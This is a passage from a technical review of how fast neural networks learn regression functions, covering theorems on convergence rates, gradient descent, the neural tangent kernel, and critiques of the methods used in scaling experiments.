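All these rates are for the network with the lowest training error, which nobody knows how to compute. The training error is a non-convex function of the weights, and gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching its minimum. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers other training methods through Δ, the average amount by which a method's training error exceeds the lowest in the network class. If Δ is no larger than the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, the method achieves that rate. If Δ is larger, the excess error is bounded above and below by constant multiples of Δ. The theorem therefore doesn't give a rate for gradient descent without a bound on its Δ.

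The network class is also unlike the networks people train. Schmidt-Hieber allows more weights than examples, but only about n^(t/(2s+t))·log n of them may be non-zero. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 non-zero weights for the pairwise tree with a million examples. The network is overparameterised only if we count the weights that must be zero. Kohler and Langer drop the sparsity condition and use fully connected layers, but they limit the width. For the same problem, their formula gives about ten neurons per layer and again about 1,400 weights in total. Langer's theorem, which uses the sigmoid activation, fixes the number of layers and limits the width similarly.

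These counts describe only how size should grow with n. In Kohler and Langer's construction for wide networks, each two-variable piece with s = 2 needs at least 24,576 neurons per layer, so the 50 pieces at the bottom of the tree need 1.2 million. Kohler and Langer did not try to keep these constants small, but a practitioner with a million examples could not follow the theorem literally and keep the number of weights below n.

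The network's size is limited because a larger network can predict worse. In simulations with the quantile loss, Han and colleagues found that the excess error rose again once the network became too wide or too deep, though a range of sizes did about equally well. A dense network that can interpolate the training data also has many global minimisers, so knowing that a function is one of them tells us little about it. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) cites a 2021 proof that such networks, trained by gradient descent, can reach the global minimum of the training error and still predict poorly on new data.

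The least-squares theorems show that a suitable class of networks is rich enough to contain a good approximation and small enough for n examples to identify one. They do not show whether training finds it. Braun and colleagues describe a "big gap" between the estimates in the theorems and those that people can use.

One method estimates a projection-pursuit model with a network that a computer can fit exactly. It draws the model's directions at random, fixes the inner weights accordingly, and finds the output weights by solving a linear system. After enough repetitions with new directions, it reaches the one-dimensional rate, up to a logarithmic factor. But it requires knowing in advance that the target has projection-pursuit form, and the number of repetitions can be very large. The input dimension no longer slows the rate, but it increases the computation needed. In ten dimensions, a random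 direction falls within 0.1 radians of a given line about once in four billion draws.

### Rates for networks trained by gradient descent

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 analyse gradient descent itself. Kohler considers a heavily overparameterised network of many small deep networks in parallel, with an output layer that adds them up, and proves that when gradient descent trains all the weights, the excess error falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d)+ε) for arbitrarily small ε > 0. This is essentially Stone's rate, so it still depends on the full input dimension d.

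The proof has three parts.

1. The weights stay bounded during training, so the network stays within a set of functions of limited complexity despite its size.
2. With so many random starting weights, some network close to the initial one is very likely to approximate the target well.
3. Near its starting point, the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which makes gradient descent as easy to analyse as it is on a convex problem.

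Kohler adds that the same rate holds if only the output weights change and the others keep their random initial values, so the guarantee does not depend on learning the inner weights. This matters for compositional targets because the least-squares argument for them relies on inner layers that compute the right intermediate functions. Kohler also mentions earlier overparameterised networks that exploit a target's structure as a sum of functions of few inputs, but those estimates had been modified for that structure.

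Low-dimensional inputs have proved easier. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, write that even for independent examples it was not known whether networks trained by gradient descent benefit from either kind of structure, unless the network or the number of training steps grows exponentially with n. They settle the manifold case with an overparameterised network whose error falls like n^(−2s/(2s+d*)+ε) when the inputs lie exactly on a d*-dimensional manifold. The examples may depend on one another, as in a time series, if the dependence decays exponentially. As in Kohler's earlier proof, the inner weights stay close to their random starting values. Local averaging also adapts to a manifold without learning any features, so it makes sense that this case was solved first.

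Another paper by the same three mathematicians, *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026), replaces the ε with a logarithmic factor. Each hidden neuron in its network keeps only a few randomly chosen connections to the previous layer, and training stops once the step sizes add up to a fixed total. The pruned network is still heavily overparameterised. The estimate reaches the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) in general and n^(−2s/(2s+d*)) when the inputs lie near a manifold. The method isn't fully adaptive, because the theorem uses s and d* to set the range of the initial weights.

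We learn very little from this theorem about finite samples. With 100 inputs near a three-dimensional manifold, s = 2 and a million examples, the bound's polynomial factor in n is about 0.0004, but its logarithmic factor is (log n)^187, or about 10^213. The inputs can lie at most about 10^(−34) from the manifold, ignoring constants. The required width is polynomial in n, but even with one input and s = 1, each layer needs more than n^26 neurons. With ten inputs and s = 2, the exponent is over 67 billion.

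Kohler and colleagues tested the pruned network with 2,000 neurons per layer, far fewer than the theorem requires, on a target with one input. With 400 examples and the lower of two noise levels, its median squared error was 0.0018, compared with 0.0014 for an ordinary network with five hidden layers and 0.0016 for a smoothing spline. The method works about as well as the standard ones, but an experiment with one input cannot show whether it adapts to a manifold.

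The closest recent result for compositional targets is weaker in a different way. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, require the total number of hidden neurons to grow more slowly than n, but allow the number of weights to exceed n. For example, two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each have 100 million weights between them. With a million examples, that is 100 weights per example but one neuron for every 50 examples. The network is overparameterised in the usual sense, and its inner weights have to be learned, unlike in Kohler's proofs. They show that the main directions in each layer's weight matrix converge to those of the best network. With a further condition on how errors grow from layer to layer, the predictions converge too.

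This is consistency, meaning that the error eventually goes to zero, without a dimension-free rate exponent. The theorem also assumes much of what one would like to prove about training. The best network must be unique, apart from changes such as reordering neurons that leave the loss the same. The training procedure that Kim and colleagues analyse must be stable around that network, and the result carries over to ordinary training only if the training error ends up close enough to its minimum. They count it as an advantage that their theory does not depend on the optimiser or the scale of the initial weights, but a theory that assumes successful optimisation cannot explain why gradient descent succeeds. There are proofs that gradient descent finds hidden structure for narrower families of targets, such as functions of a few unknown directions, and these proofs have to track how the inner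 weights change during training.

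## What do controlled experiments show?

Experiments on synthetic data can measure how fast an ordinary trained network learns, which the theorems about least-squares networks do not establish. The experimenter chooses the target f, the dimension d and the noise level σ, and generates the noise, so they can calculate the excess error directly. Repeating the learning curve at several values of d shows whether its slope flattens as d increases.

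The slopes in these experiments depend at least as much on the training method as on the target. Without weight decay, gradient descent on noisy labels learns even a linear function very slowly once the function has five inputs. On noise-free labels, networks learn much more complicated functions at about the rate that smoothness theory predicts.

### A linear target with noisy labels

The most direct test of gradient descent comes from Liang, Qiao and colleagues. Their target is f(x) = w·x, with w a fixed unit vector, and their inputs are spread evenly through the unit ball. They varied d from 1 to 5 and doubled n from 32 up to 512, with σ = 1. Each network had two layers and 4n neurons, which gives about 28 weights per label at every n when d = 5.

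Liang and colleagues trained these networks in two ways and took the median error of five runs. Plain gradient descent, with a step size of 0.2 and no weight decay, gave slopes that fell rapidly with dimension, to about 0.1 at d = 5. A step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1 gave slopes above 0.5. In an appendix, they cut the noise to σ = 0.5, the width to 2n and the decay to 0.01, and the slopes again became shallower as d grew. A little weight decay may therefore not be enough, but three settings changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

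A slope of 0.1 is poor on this problem, as two simple methods show. The first, ordinary least squares, fits d + 1 coefficients, one per input plus a constant. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, recall that least squares with p coefficients has an error of exactly σ²p/n when the target is in the fitted class. Here that is (d + 1)/n, so the exponent is 1 in every dimension. The second method always predicts zero. Its error is the average of (w·x)², which is 1/(d + 2) for points spread evenly through the ball.

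| Inputs d | Always predicting zero | Least squares, n = 32 | Least squares, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.34 | 0.021 |

The flattening therefore occurs because this way of training this network works less well as dimension increases, not because the target is difficult. Stone's lower bound concerns the hardest function in a smoothness class, and a linear function is about the easiest.

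The same baselines help interpret a ten-input experiment by Liang and colleagues. With 512 examples, σ = 1 and a step size of 0.9, plain gradient descent had an error of 1.105, about 13 times that of always predicting zero and 50 times that of least squares. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, the error fell to 0.055, which is only a third below that of predicting zero and still more than twice that of least squares. Weight decay stopped the network from memorising the noise, but the network was still far from learning the linear function.

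### How far to trust those slopes

The main difficulty is that the learning curves probably show the squared distance from f only at the points the network trained on. Liang and colleagues never mention fresh test inputs, the theorem that the experiment illustrates bounds the error at the training inputs, and the ten-input figures are labelled "train MSE".

A network that memorises every label has an error of about σ² at the training inputs, whatever n and d are, so its learning curve there is flat even in one dimension. Error at fresh inputs can be much lower. For example, a function that equals f except for a very narrow spike at each training point has an error of σ² at the training inputs and almost none elsewhere.

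So the safest reading of the plain gradient descent curves is that the network memorises more of the noise as d grows. Another experiment in the paper, with 512 examples, 1,024 neurons and a step size of 0.5, supports this. The training loss fell steadily as d rose from 1 to 6, while the distance from f at the training inputs increased. These curves do not show whether the excess error at fresh inputs has the same slope.

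The range of n is also short, only 16-fold. Over that range, an exponent of 0.1 reduces the error by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 4 for an exponent of 0.5 and 16 for least squares. Chance can noticeably shift the fitted slope. For least squares with five inputs, the logarithm of the error from one random training set has a standard deviation of about 0.63. The median of five independent sets has a standard deviation of about 0.34, and a line fitted through five such medians, one at each n, has a slope with a standard error of about 0.15. If the five runs at each n share one training set and differ only in their initial weights, the standard error is nearer 0.3.

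Errors close to the noise level vary less than this because they average over hundreds of labels. The gap between 0.1 and "above 0.5" is therefore probably real, though the exact values are less certain.

Another problem is that the two training methods differ in step size as well as weight decay. If both ran for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller step size trained much less, which can itself keep a network from fitting noise. In the appendix, Liang and colleagues describe the slope at d = 5 without weight decay as almost flat, and the larger step size did worse than the smaller one. Reducing the step size evidently doesn't fix the problem by itself, so weight decay probably accounts for most of the improvement. Running both step sizes with and without weight decay would separate the two effects.

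The slope with weight decay also cannot be a true rate exponent if the decay stays at 0.1. The penalty pulls the fitted function towards zero however much data there is, so the error must eventually level off above zero. It can keep falling only if the penalty shrinks as n grows.

Finally, the signal gets weaker as inputs are added. The average of (w·x)² drops from 0.33 at d = 1 to 0.14 at d = 5, while the noise variance stays at 1. Some of the apparent effect of dimension could therefore come from the lower signal-to-noise ratio. Rescaling the target to have the same variance at every d would remove this doubt.

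### Moving the inputs around

Even if plain gradient descent memorises noise when inputs fill a ball, it may memorise less when they are arranged differently. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, using two-layer networks of 1,000 neurons trained for 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.4. The targets were quadratic functions or other ReLU networks, and results were averaged over six runs at each n. They measured the distance from f on the training set, which they describe as a test of resistance to memorising noise.

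One set of experiments kept d = 5 and used a parameter α to vary how close the inputs were to the surface of the unit ball. The probability that an input lies within a distance e of the surface is e^α, so a small α puts almost all the inputs near the surface. At α = 0.1, half of them are within 0.001 of it. At α = 5, half are within 0.13 of the centre. The slopes became steeper as α increased from 0.1 to 0.3, 1.5 and 5.

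This shows that d alone does not determine the slope, even for a fixed training method. The explanation is less certain. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues argue that a neuron can more easily isolate a few points near the surface and fit their noise. But moving the inputs toward the centre also makes the target simpler, because a smooth function is nearly linear within 0.13 of the centre. At α = 5, the data are therefore harder to memorise, but the target is also easier to fit.

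In another set of experiments, the inputs lay on 20 straight lines in a space of dimension d = 10, 50, 100 or 500. The slopes hardly changed as d grew, whereas they became shallower for inputs spread through a ball. We would expect this from the manifold theorems.

Much of this result follows from the geometry of gradient descent, though. Twenty lines span at most 40 dimensions, even if none of them passes through the origin. Each update to a neuron's input weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it stays within that span. Any part of the weights outside the span never changes and never affects the output on the data. Going from 50 dimensions to 500 can therefore change little besides the angles between the lines and the effective size of the initial weights. A curved surface that bends through all 500 dimensions would be a more demanding test.

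Comparing different arrangements of points in the same space is more informative. In 50 dimensions with σ = 1, a network trained on points from a sphere had an error of 1.02, which is what complete memorisation of the noise would give. The same training on points from 20 lines gave an error of 0.07. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues also used one fixed predictor to label 30,000 images of handwritten digits and 30,000 Gaussian inputs. The network soon interpolated the Gaussian data but resisted overfitting the images for tens of thousands of steps. Each comparison used only one sample size, so these experiments show that memorisation differs but not whether the rate exponent does.

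### Labels without noise

When the labels have no noise, theory gives an exponent of 4/d for s = 2. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* with a "teacher" network that generates the labels and a "student" network that learns from them. Both have two hidden layers, with 96 neurons per layer in the teacher and 192 in the student. The teacher's weights are random. The inputs are spread evenly through a cube of 2 to 9 dimensions.

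The student trained for 40,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Bahri and colleagues measured its error on a fixed test set, combined the results from eight random seeds and fitted an exponent for each dimension d. The exponents closely followed 4/d, which falls from 2 in two dimensions to 0.44 in nine. They report similar results for other network sizes.

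The agreement goes well beyond what they could prove. Their theorem guarantees an exponent of only 1/d, for a student that fits every training label exactly, and it assumes that the loss, the student and the target are all Lipschitz. The value 4/d comes from an informal argument about local linear fits, like the one by Bahl and colleagues.

A single curve with the predicted slope would only weakly support that argument, because other mechanisms also produce power laws. Novikov shows that three distinct mechanisms give learning curves of indistinguishable shape. In one of them, the power law comes from how often rare situations occur and does not involve the dimension of a space. Eight slopes that change with d as predicted are much harder to explain by coincidence.

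These results are evidence that overparameterisation does not escape the curse, at least in this setting. The student has about 40,000 weights and is overparameterised for any smaller training set, yet its error falls only at the rate that the best possible method can guarantee for a generic target with s = 2. The target here is far from generic because the teacher has at most about 10,000 weights. In principle, a method with enough data could identify the teacher and then learn at a rate independent of d, but the student's error showed no sign of this over the range that Bahri and colleagues measured.

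At d = 5 the predicted exponent is 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for plain gradient descent on the noisy linear target. In theory, noise explains only part of this gap, because when s = 2 it lowers the exponent from 0.8 to no less than 0.44. The experiments also differ in depth, optimiser and stopping rule. Bahri and colleagues used early stopping and a separate test set, while Liang, Qiao and colleagues probably measured error at the training inputs. Adding only label noise to the teacher–student experiment would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

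### Slopes that stay steep

Some sweeps find an exponent near 1 in every dimension. This is the usual rate when a method estimates a fixed number of quantities from many more examples, as least squares does. Bahri and colleagues produced it deliberately by training networks of roughly 1,000 weights on far larger data sets. The gap between the test loss and its limiting value shrank in proportion to 1/n for a range of architectures and data sets. The limiting value was above zero because such a small network cannot represent the target exactly. An exponent near 1 therefore does not show that a network has escaped the curse of dimensionality, since its loss may still level off at a high value.

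Liu and colleagues varied the dimension d and noise level σ in experiments on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build a function by adding or multiplying functions of one variable and then applying further one-variable functions. The target functions also had this form. The fitted exponent rose from 0.88 to 1.08 as d increased from 5 to 20, and from 0.88 to 1.01 as σ increased from 0.05 to 0.5. On the same data, two methods that did not use this structure did worse as d increased.

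This confirms that the right structural assumption can remove d from the slope, but not that a network can discover the structure, because the experimenters supplied it. With noisy labels, no method can learn even a single unknown constant at a rate faster than 1/n, so 1.08 cannot be the curve's asymptotic exponent. It is also odd for a problem to become easier with more inputs and more noise. Liu and colleagues caution that a slope fitted over a finite range of n is not an exponent.

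*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports a test error of about 0.15·d²/n for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on a classification task, in which the network predicts a category instead of a number. In this task, called "noisy 2-XOR", two coordinates determine the category and the others are irrelevant. The slope is again 1, and dimension affects only the constant.

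The test is small. The experimenters varied n only at d = 6, where there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs. A random sample of 64 examples includes about 63% of them, so a network could achieve a low error largely by memorising its training examples. They varied d only at n = 64, so the results show how error depends on dimension at one sample size, but not whether the slope of error against n also depends on dimension.

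### Measuring a slope well

A convincing experiment would calculate the distance from f on fresh inputs. Using noisy test labels and subtracting σ² is much less precise. With σ = 1 and 10,000 test examples, the average squared noise varies by about 0.014 from one test set to another, which is more than the total error of least squares at n = 512 and d = 5. Reporting the distance from f at the training inputs is also useful, because comparing the two distances separates memorised noise from poor prediction between the training examples.

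The sample sizes should cover several factors of ten. If each point on the curve has a random error of 20%, five sample sizes from 32 to 512 give a slope with a standard error of about 0.09, so a true exponent of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Five sample sizes from 32 to 320,000 reduce the standard error to under 0.03.

An interval for the slope also has to include every source of randomness. The experimenter can draw a new training set, target and set of initial weights for each repetition, fit a slope to each, and report how much the slopes vary. The scatter of points around one fitted line isn't enough. Bahri and colleagues, for instance, took their smaller training sets from a larger one, so neighbouring points on a curve share examples and their errors are not independent.

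Tuning matters because the best settings change with n. A penalty that helps with 100 examples may dominate the error with 100,000, and the same number of training steps may be too many for a small data set and too few for a large one. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) cites earlier work that often found exponents far below 0.5 and took poor fits as a sign that the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, needed better tuning. A fair comparison puts the same tuning effort into each method. It chooses the step size, weight decay and stopping time afresh at each n, using held-out noisy labels as a practitioner would, and only then calculates the error against f.

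A plateau can make a steep curve look shallow. Least squares with five inputs and σ = 1 has an error of 6/n. If we add a constant 0.05, as a fixed penalty might, the total falls from 0.24 to 0.06 between 32 and 512 examples, an average slope of 0.49 instead of 1. Plateaus can also come at the start. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) analyses networks with a quadratic activation and finds that strong regularisation holds the error constant at first. The error begins to fall quickly only when n reaches the order of λ²d², where λ is the strength of the penalty. An experiment that stopped before then would give a slope near zero, which a reader might attribute to the dimension. Plotting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sample sizes shows both kinds of plateau.

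The noise level needs similar care because the slope changes from its noise-free value to its noisy one at about n = σ^(−d/2), for s = 2 and a target of unit scale. With five inputs, this crossover comes at about six examples even for σ = 0.5, so the noisy sweeps by Liang, Qiao and colleagues are entirely in the noisy regime. The sweep by Bahri and colleagues is entirely in the noise-free regime. None of these experiments tests whether the exponent moves from 0.8 towards 0.44. A curve from 30 to 300,000 examples, with σ = 0.1, five inputs and a target with s = 2, could test this because it would span the crossover.

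Running a method with a known exponent through the same procedure also helps to check the experiment. The LessWrong post *investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data* does this before turning to networks. It uses nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training example, on synthetic data where the expected slope is −0.5. The fitted slope was −0.49 over ten runs, and changing the number of coordinates made no difference. For a linear target, least squares can provide the same check. If its measured exponent is not close to 1 in every dimension, the experiment is faulty and the network's slope is not yet worth interpreting.

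## Does a wider network learn at a steeper slope?

A wider network generally does not learn at a steeper slope. If we widen a network but keep the data, depth and training method the same, its learning curve approaches that of a kernel method. After that, adding neurons changes neither the height nor the slope of the curve. Some theorems about very wide networks give exponents close to 1/2 for any number of inputs d, but only for targets that become smoother as d grows. On rougher targets, the same networks learn at rates that get worse with d.

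### How a wide network becomes a kernel method

Take a two-layer network of width K with no biases:

f̂(x) = (v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + v_Kφ(w_K·x)) / √K

The input weights start at random values of ordinary size, and each output weight is 1 or −1. The random terms partly cancel, so dividing their sum by √K keeps the initial output at an ordinary size.

1. Each neuron moves very little. If all K neurons shift by about 1/√K in helpful directions, each changes the output by about 1/K, and together they change it by about 1. With a million neurons, each one moves by about a thousandth.
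2. After such small moves, almost every neuron is active on the same training inputs as before. The output is therefore nearly a linear function of the weights, and its gradient hardly changes during training.
3. In a linear model, one step of gradient descent changes the prediction at x by η times the sum of κ(x, xᵢ)·(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) over the training examples. Here κ(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′. This similarity function is the neural tangent kernel.
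4. As K grows, the average over random neurons settles down, and κ becomes a fixed formula that depends on the architecture but not on the labels.

For inputs of length 1, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, give the formula

κ(x, x′) = (x·x′)·(π − angle between x and x′)/(2π)

The factor after x·x′ is the share of random neurons that are active on both inputs. The similarity is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and zero for inputs at right angles.

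Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review a theorem that makes the link precise for two-layer ReLU networks with a suitable initialisation. For any tolerance, the predictions of a wide enough network stay within that tolerance of the kernel method's at every input and throughout training, with high probability, so its excess error is also close to the kernel method's. In the proofs by Hu and colleagues, the required width grows with n, so the kernel limit describes a network that widens as the sample grows.

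### How the eigenvalues set the slope

The eigenfunctions of a kernel κ are functions ψ₁, ψ₂, … of the input that the kernel only rescales. Averaging κ(x, x′)·ψⱼ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives λⱼ·ψⱼ(x), where λⱼ is the eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials.

We can write a target as a weighted sum of these patterns, and gradient descent fits each pattern at its own speed. After training time T (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), about e^(−λⱼT) of pattern j remains unlearned. The network has fitted the patterns with λⱼ well above 1/T and has hardly started on those well below it, so the stopping time acts as a cutoff.

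Suppose that λⱼ falls like j^(−q). About T^(1/q) patterns then lie above the cutoff, and estimating each one from n noisy labels adds about σ²/n to the error. The patterns below the cutoff add whatever part of the target they contain. To bound that part, let R² be the sum, over all patterns, of the squared coefficient divided by λⱼ. The kernel's own function space consists of the targets with finite R, and for these the missing part is at most R²/T. So

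excess error ≈ R²/T + σ²·T^(1/q)/n

The terms balance when T is proportional to n^(q/(q+1)), and the error is then of order n^(−q/(q+1)). A penalty on the squared weights has the same effect as stopping early, with the penalty strength in place of 1/T.

For inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, Hu and colleagues calculate that q = d/(d−1). The error therefore falls like n^(−d/(2d−1)), which is also the best worst-case rate over the kernel's space. They prove this rate for a finite overparameterised network trained with weight decay, but for early stopping they prove it only for the kernel itself. Without weight decay, the network's error stays above a fixed level if training is too short or continues until the network fits the noise exactly.

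Yang and Li (2024) show in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* that a finite wide network trained with early stopping has the same rate as early-stopped kernel regression, for any distribution of bounded inputs.

### Why the exponent looks free of the curse

The exponent d/(2d−1) is 0.53 with ten inputs and 0.503 with a hundred, so halving the error takes about four times as much data in either case. The exponent barely changes because the functions in the kernel's space must be smoother as d grows. Li and colleagues note that on a domain of D dimensions, a kernel whose own space consists of functions with smoothness m has q = 2m/D. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so q = d/(d−1) means m = d/2. Putting s = d/2 and d − 1 dimensions into Stone's formula gives exactly d/(2d−1).

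Functions in the kernel's space must therefore have five derivatives when there are ten inputs and fifty when there are a hundred. With three or more inputs, the space excludes functions as simple as a single ReLU neuron, which is too rough because of its kink.

A newer theorem by Yang and Li, in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026), has steeper exponents for the same reason. They train both layers of a wide network with a fixed matrix that reweights the neurons. In the mildest case they allow, for inputs without heavy tails, the exponent is 5(d+3)/(6d+15), up to a logarithmic factor in the rate. With ten inputs that is 0.87, which Stone's formula gives only at a smoothness of 32.5. For inputs on a sphere, they also show that ordinary kernel gradient descent has the same rate, so their contribution is a guarantee for the finite network, not a faster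 rate.

These results also depend on how training starts. A randomly initialised network computes a random function, which gradient descent must remove. Many proofs avoid this by arranging the neurons so that their initial outputs cancel, and the weight decay used by Hu and colleagues shrinks the initial weights until they no longer matter. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 result for wide networks whose weights all start as independent standard normal values. In the kernel regime, the best rate these networks reach is n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is.

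| Inputs d | Exponent in the kernel's own space | Smoothness that space requires | Exponent with a random initial function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.03 |

The network in effect has to learn the difference between the target and its own random starting function, which is rougher than the target. A random, infinitely wide ReLU network has a smoothness of about s = 3/2, for which Stone's formula gives 3/(d+3). With 100 inputs, halving the error then takes about 22 billion times as much data. Li and colleagues report that the researchers who obtained this result took it as a sign that kernel theory and practical networks diverge, since practical networks do start from random functions.

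### Rougher targets

Most targets of interest are less smooth than the kernel's space requires. With noisy labels, Li and colleagues report that well-tuned kernel gradient descent then has the exponent 2s/(2s+d), which is Stone's. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, work out the exponent for noise-free labels. They draw the target at random from a "teacher" kernel and learn it with a "student" kernel. The exponent is

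min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d

where α_T and α_S are the powers at which the Fourier transforms of the teacher and student kernels decay at high frequencies.

The target has about s = (α_T − d)/2 derivatives, so the exponent is 2s/d if the student kernel is not the limiting factor. This equals the noise-free minimax exponent for smoothness s, but it applies to typical random targets rather than the hardest one. With n examples, a kernel method can recover roughly the n lowest-frequency components of the target, with frequencies up to about n^(1/d). The remaining components make up the error.

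For example, the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/width), has α = d + 1. If both teacher and student are Laplace kernels, the exponent is 1/d, or 0.1 with ten inputs. If the teacher is instead a Gaussian kernel, whose random functions are infinitely smooth, the Laplace student's exponent is 2 + 2/d, or 2.2. The same student's learning curve can therefore be nearly flat or very steep, depending on the target. The proof assumes that the inputs form a regular grid, but in simulations with random inputs on a sphere, the measured exponents approached the predicted values as n grew. The Laplace case is relevant to networks because ReLU tangent kernels closely resemble the Laplace kernel, according to work cited by Hu and colleagues.

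Spigler and colleagues also measured the exponent on two sets of small images. It was about 0.4 for telling odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST and about 0.1 for separating two groups of object classes in CIFAR-10. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave nearly the same exponents, as did regression and classification. Both values are far above 1/d, which is about 0.001 for MNIST's 784 pixels and 0.0003 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, but below the 1/2 that some theorems guarantee for targets in a kernel's own space.

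If d were the number of pixel values, an exponent of 2s/d would imply that the target function has more than 150 derivatives for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Spigler and colleagues instead estimated d from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as images are added, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. The implied smoothness s is then 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10. These values are only rough, because the labels are 1 or −1 and a function that jumps between them is not smooth in the usual sense.

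As a separate check, Spigler and colleagues predicted the exponents without using a dimension or a smoothness. They decomposed the labels into the kernel's eigenfunctions and measured how much of the labels lay beyond the first n. The predicted exponents, 0.36 and 0.07, were close to the measured ones. This supports the idea that a kernel method learns roughly n eigenfunctions from n examples, but it does not explain why the labels are spread over the eigenfunctions as they are.

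### When dimension grows with the data

With 100 input variables, the fixed-d exponent may not apply at any sample size an experiment could reach. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, instead let d grow with n and draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere. If n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a kernel method can fit at most the degree-ℓ polynomial part of the target. Kernel ridge regression does fit that part, and its excess error is approximately the squared norm of the target's higher-degree part.

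The barrier comes from the kernel's rotational symmetry. The kernel depends only on the angle between input vectors, so every pattern of the same degree has the same eigenvalue. With 100 variables there are 100 linear patterns, about 5,000 quadratic ones, 170,000 cubic ones and 4.4 million of degree four. The target x₁x₂ involves only two variables, but it has the same eigenvalue as every other quadratic pattern, so learning it takes thousands of examples.

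Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derive an approximate learning curve for each pattern. Apart from a factor common to all patterns, the share of pattern j's squared error that remains after n examples is

1/(1 + nλⱼ/τ)²

where τ is the ridge penalty plus a contribution from patterns not yet learned. When nλⱼ equals τ, a quarter of the error remains, and when it is nine times τ, 1% remains. Patterns of one degree share an eigenvalue, so the method learns them together, and the whole curve falls in steps. Simulations with wide networks trained by gradient descent agreed closely with the formula.

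The steps also explain the exponent of 1/2. On the sphere, a degree-ℓ pattern has an eigenvalue of order d^(−ℓ). If R stays fixed as d grows, the degree-ℓ part of the target can have squared size of only about d^(−ℓ). Learning that part from noisy labels adds about d^ℓ/n to the error, so it reduces the total error only when n exceeds d^(2ℓ). In the results that Li and colleagues review, the error therefore falls like 1/n until n = d, stays at about 1/d until n = d², falls like 1/n again until n = d³, and so on. Its average slope is 1/2, which d/(2d−1) approaches for large d.

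With 100 inputs and constants ignored, the error stays at about 0.01 from 100 examples to 10,000, then drops to 0.0001 at a million. An experimenter could measure a slope of 0 or 1 on the same curve, depending on the range of sample sizes.

*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) shows that a degree-ℓ polynomial on the sphere can be learned from n examples with an error of about d^ℓ/n, which is nearly the best possible. Reaching an error of e takes about d^ℓ/e examples, compared with about d^ℓ/e² under an earlier bound, so halving the error takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The slope is now 1 for any d, and the dimension affects only the constant, which still contains the factor d^ℓ.

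The method projects the network's updates onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel, keeping about as many as there are linearly independent polynomials of degree ℓ or less. If the user doesn't know ℓ, another algorithm finds it. Yang and Li call this feature learning, but the subspace comes from the initial kernel. The labels can influence it only through the choice of ℓ, so the method would treat x₁x₂ like any other quadratic.

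The network also has extra features, because a two-layer ReLU network without biases can only represent a linear function plus an even one. This follows from φ(w·x) = (w·x + |w·x|)/2, where the first term is linear and the second is even. Such a network could not fully learn x₁³ at any width or with any amount of data.

The theorem requires n to be at least of order d^(2ℓ), because Yang and Li also assume a fixed R. For a quadratic target with 100 inputs, that is about 100 million examples, and the error at that sample size is about 0.0001. The quadratic part of an allowed target has a squared size of at most about 0.0001, so the guarantee begins only where learning that part first gives a lower error than ignoring it.

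Real data are less symmetric than a sphere, which lowers the barrier. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates the eigenvalue of a polynomial pattern by multiplying the variances of the directions it involves and a factor that depends on its degree. A kernel can therefore learn a quadratic function of a high-variance direction before a linear function of a low-variance one. This approximation predicted kernel learning curves well on several image data sets. The asymmetry helps only if the target varies along the high-variance directions, because the kernel does not adapt to the labels. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task that a regularised network with movable features can learn from about d examples, while the tangent kernel needs about d².

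### Deep networks under ordinary smoothness

Kohler objects that smoothness measured in a kernel's norm is hard to interpret, and he uses ordinary derivatives in his theorems instead. His 2025 rate for overparameterised deep networks is essentially Stone's and extends two earlier results for rougher targets.

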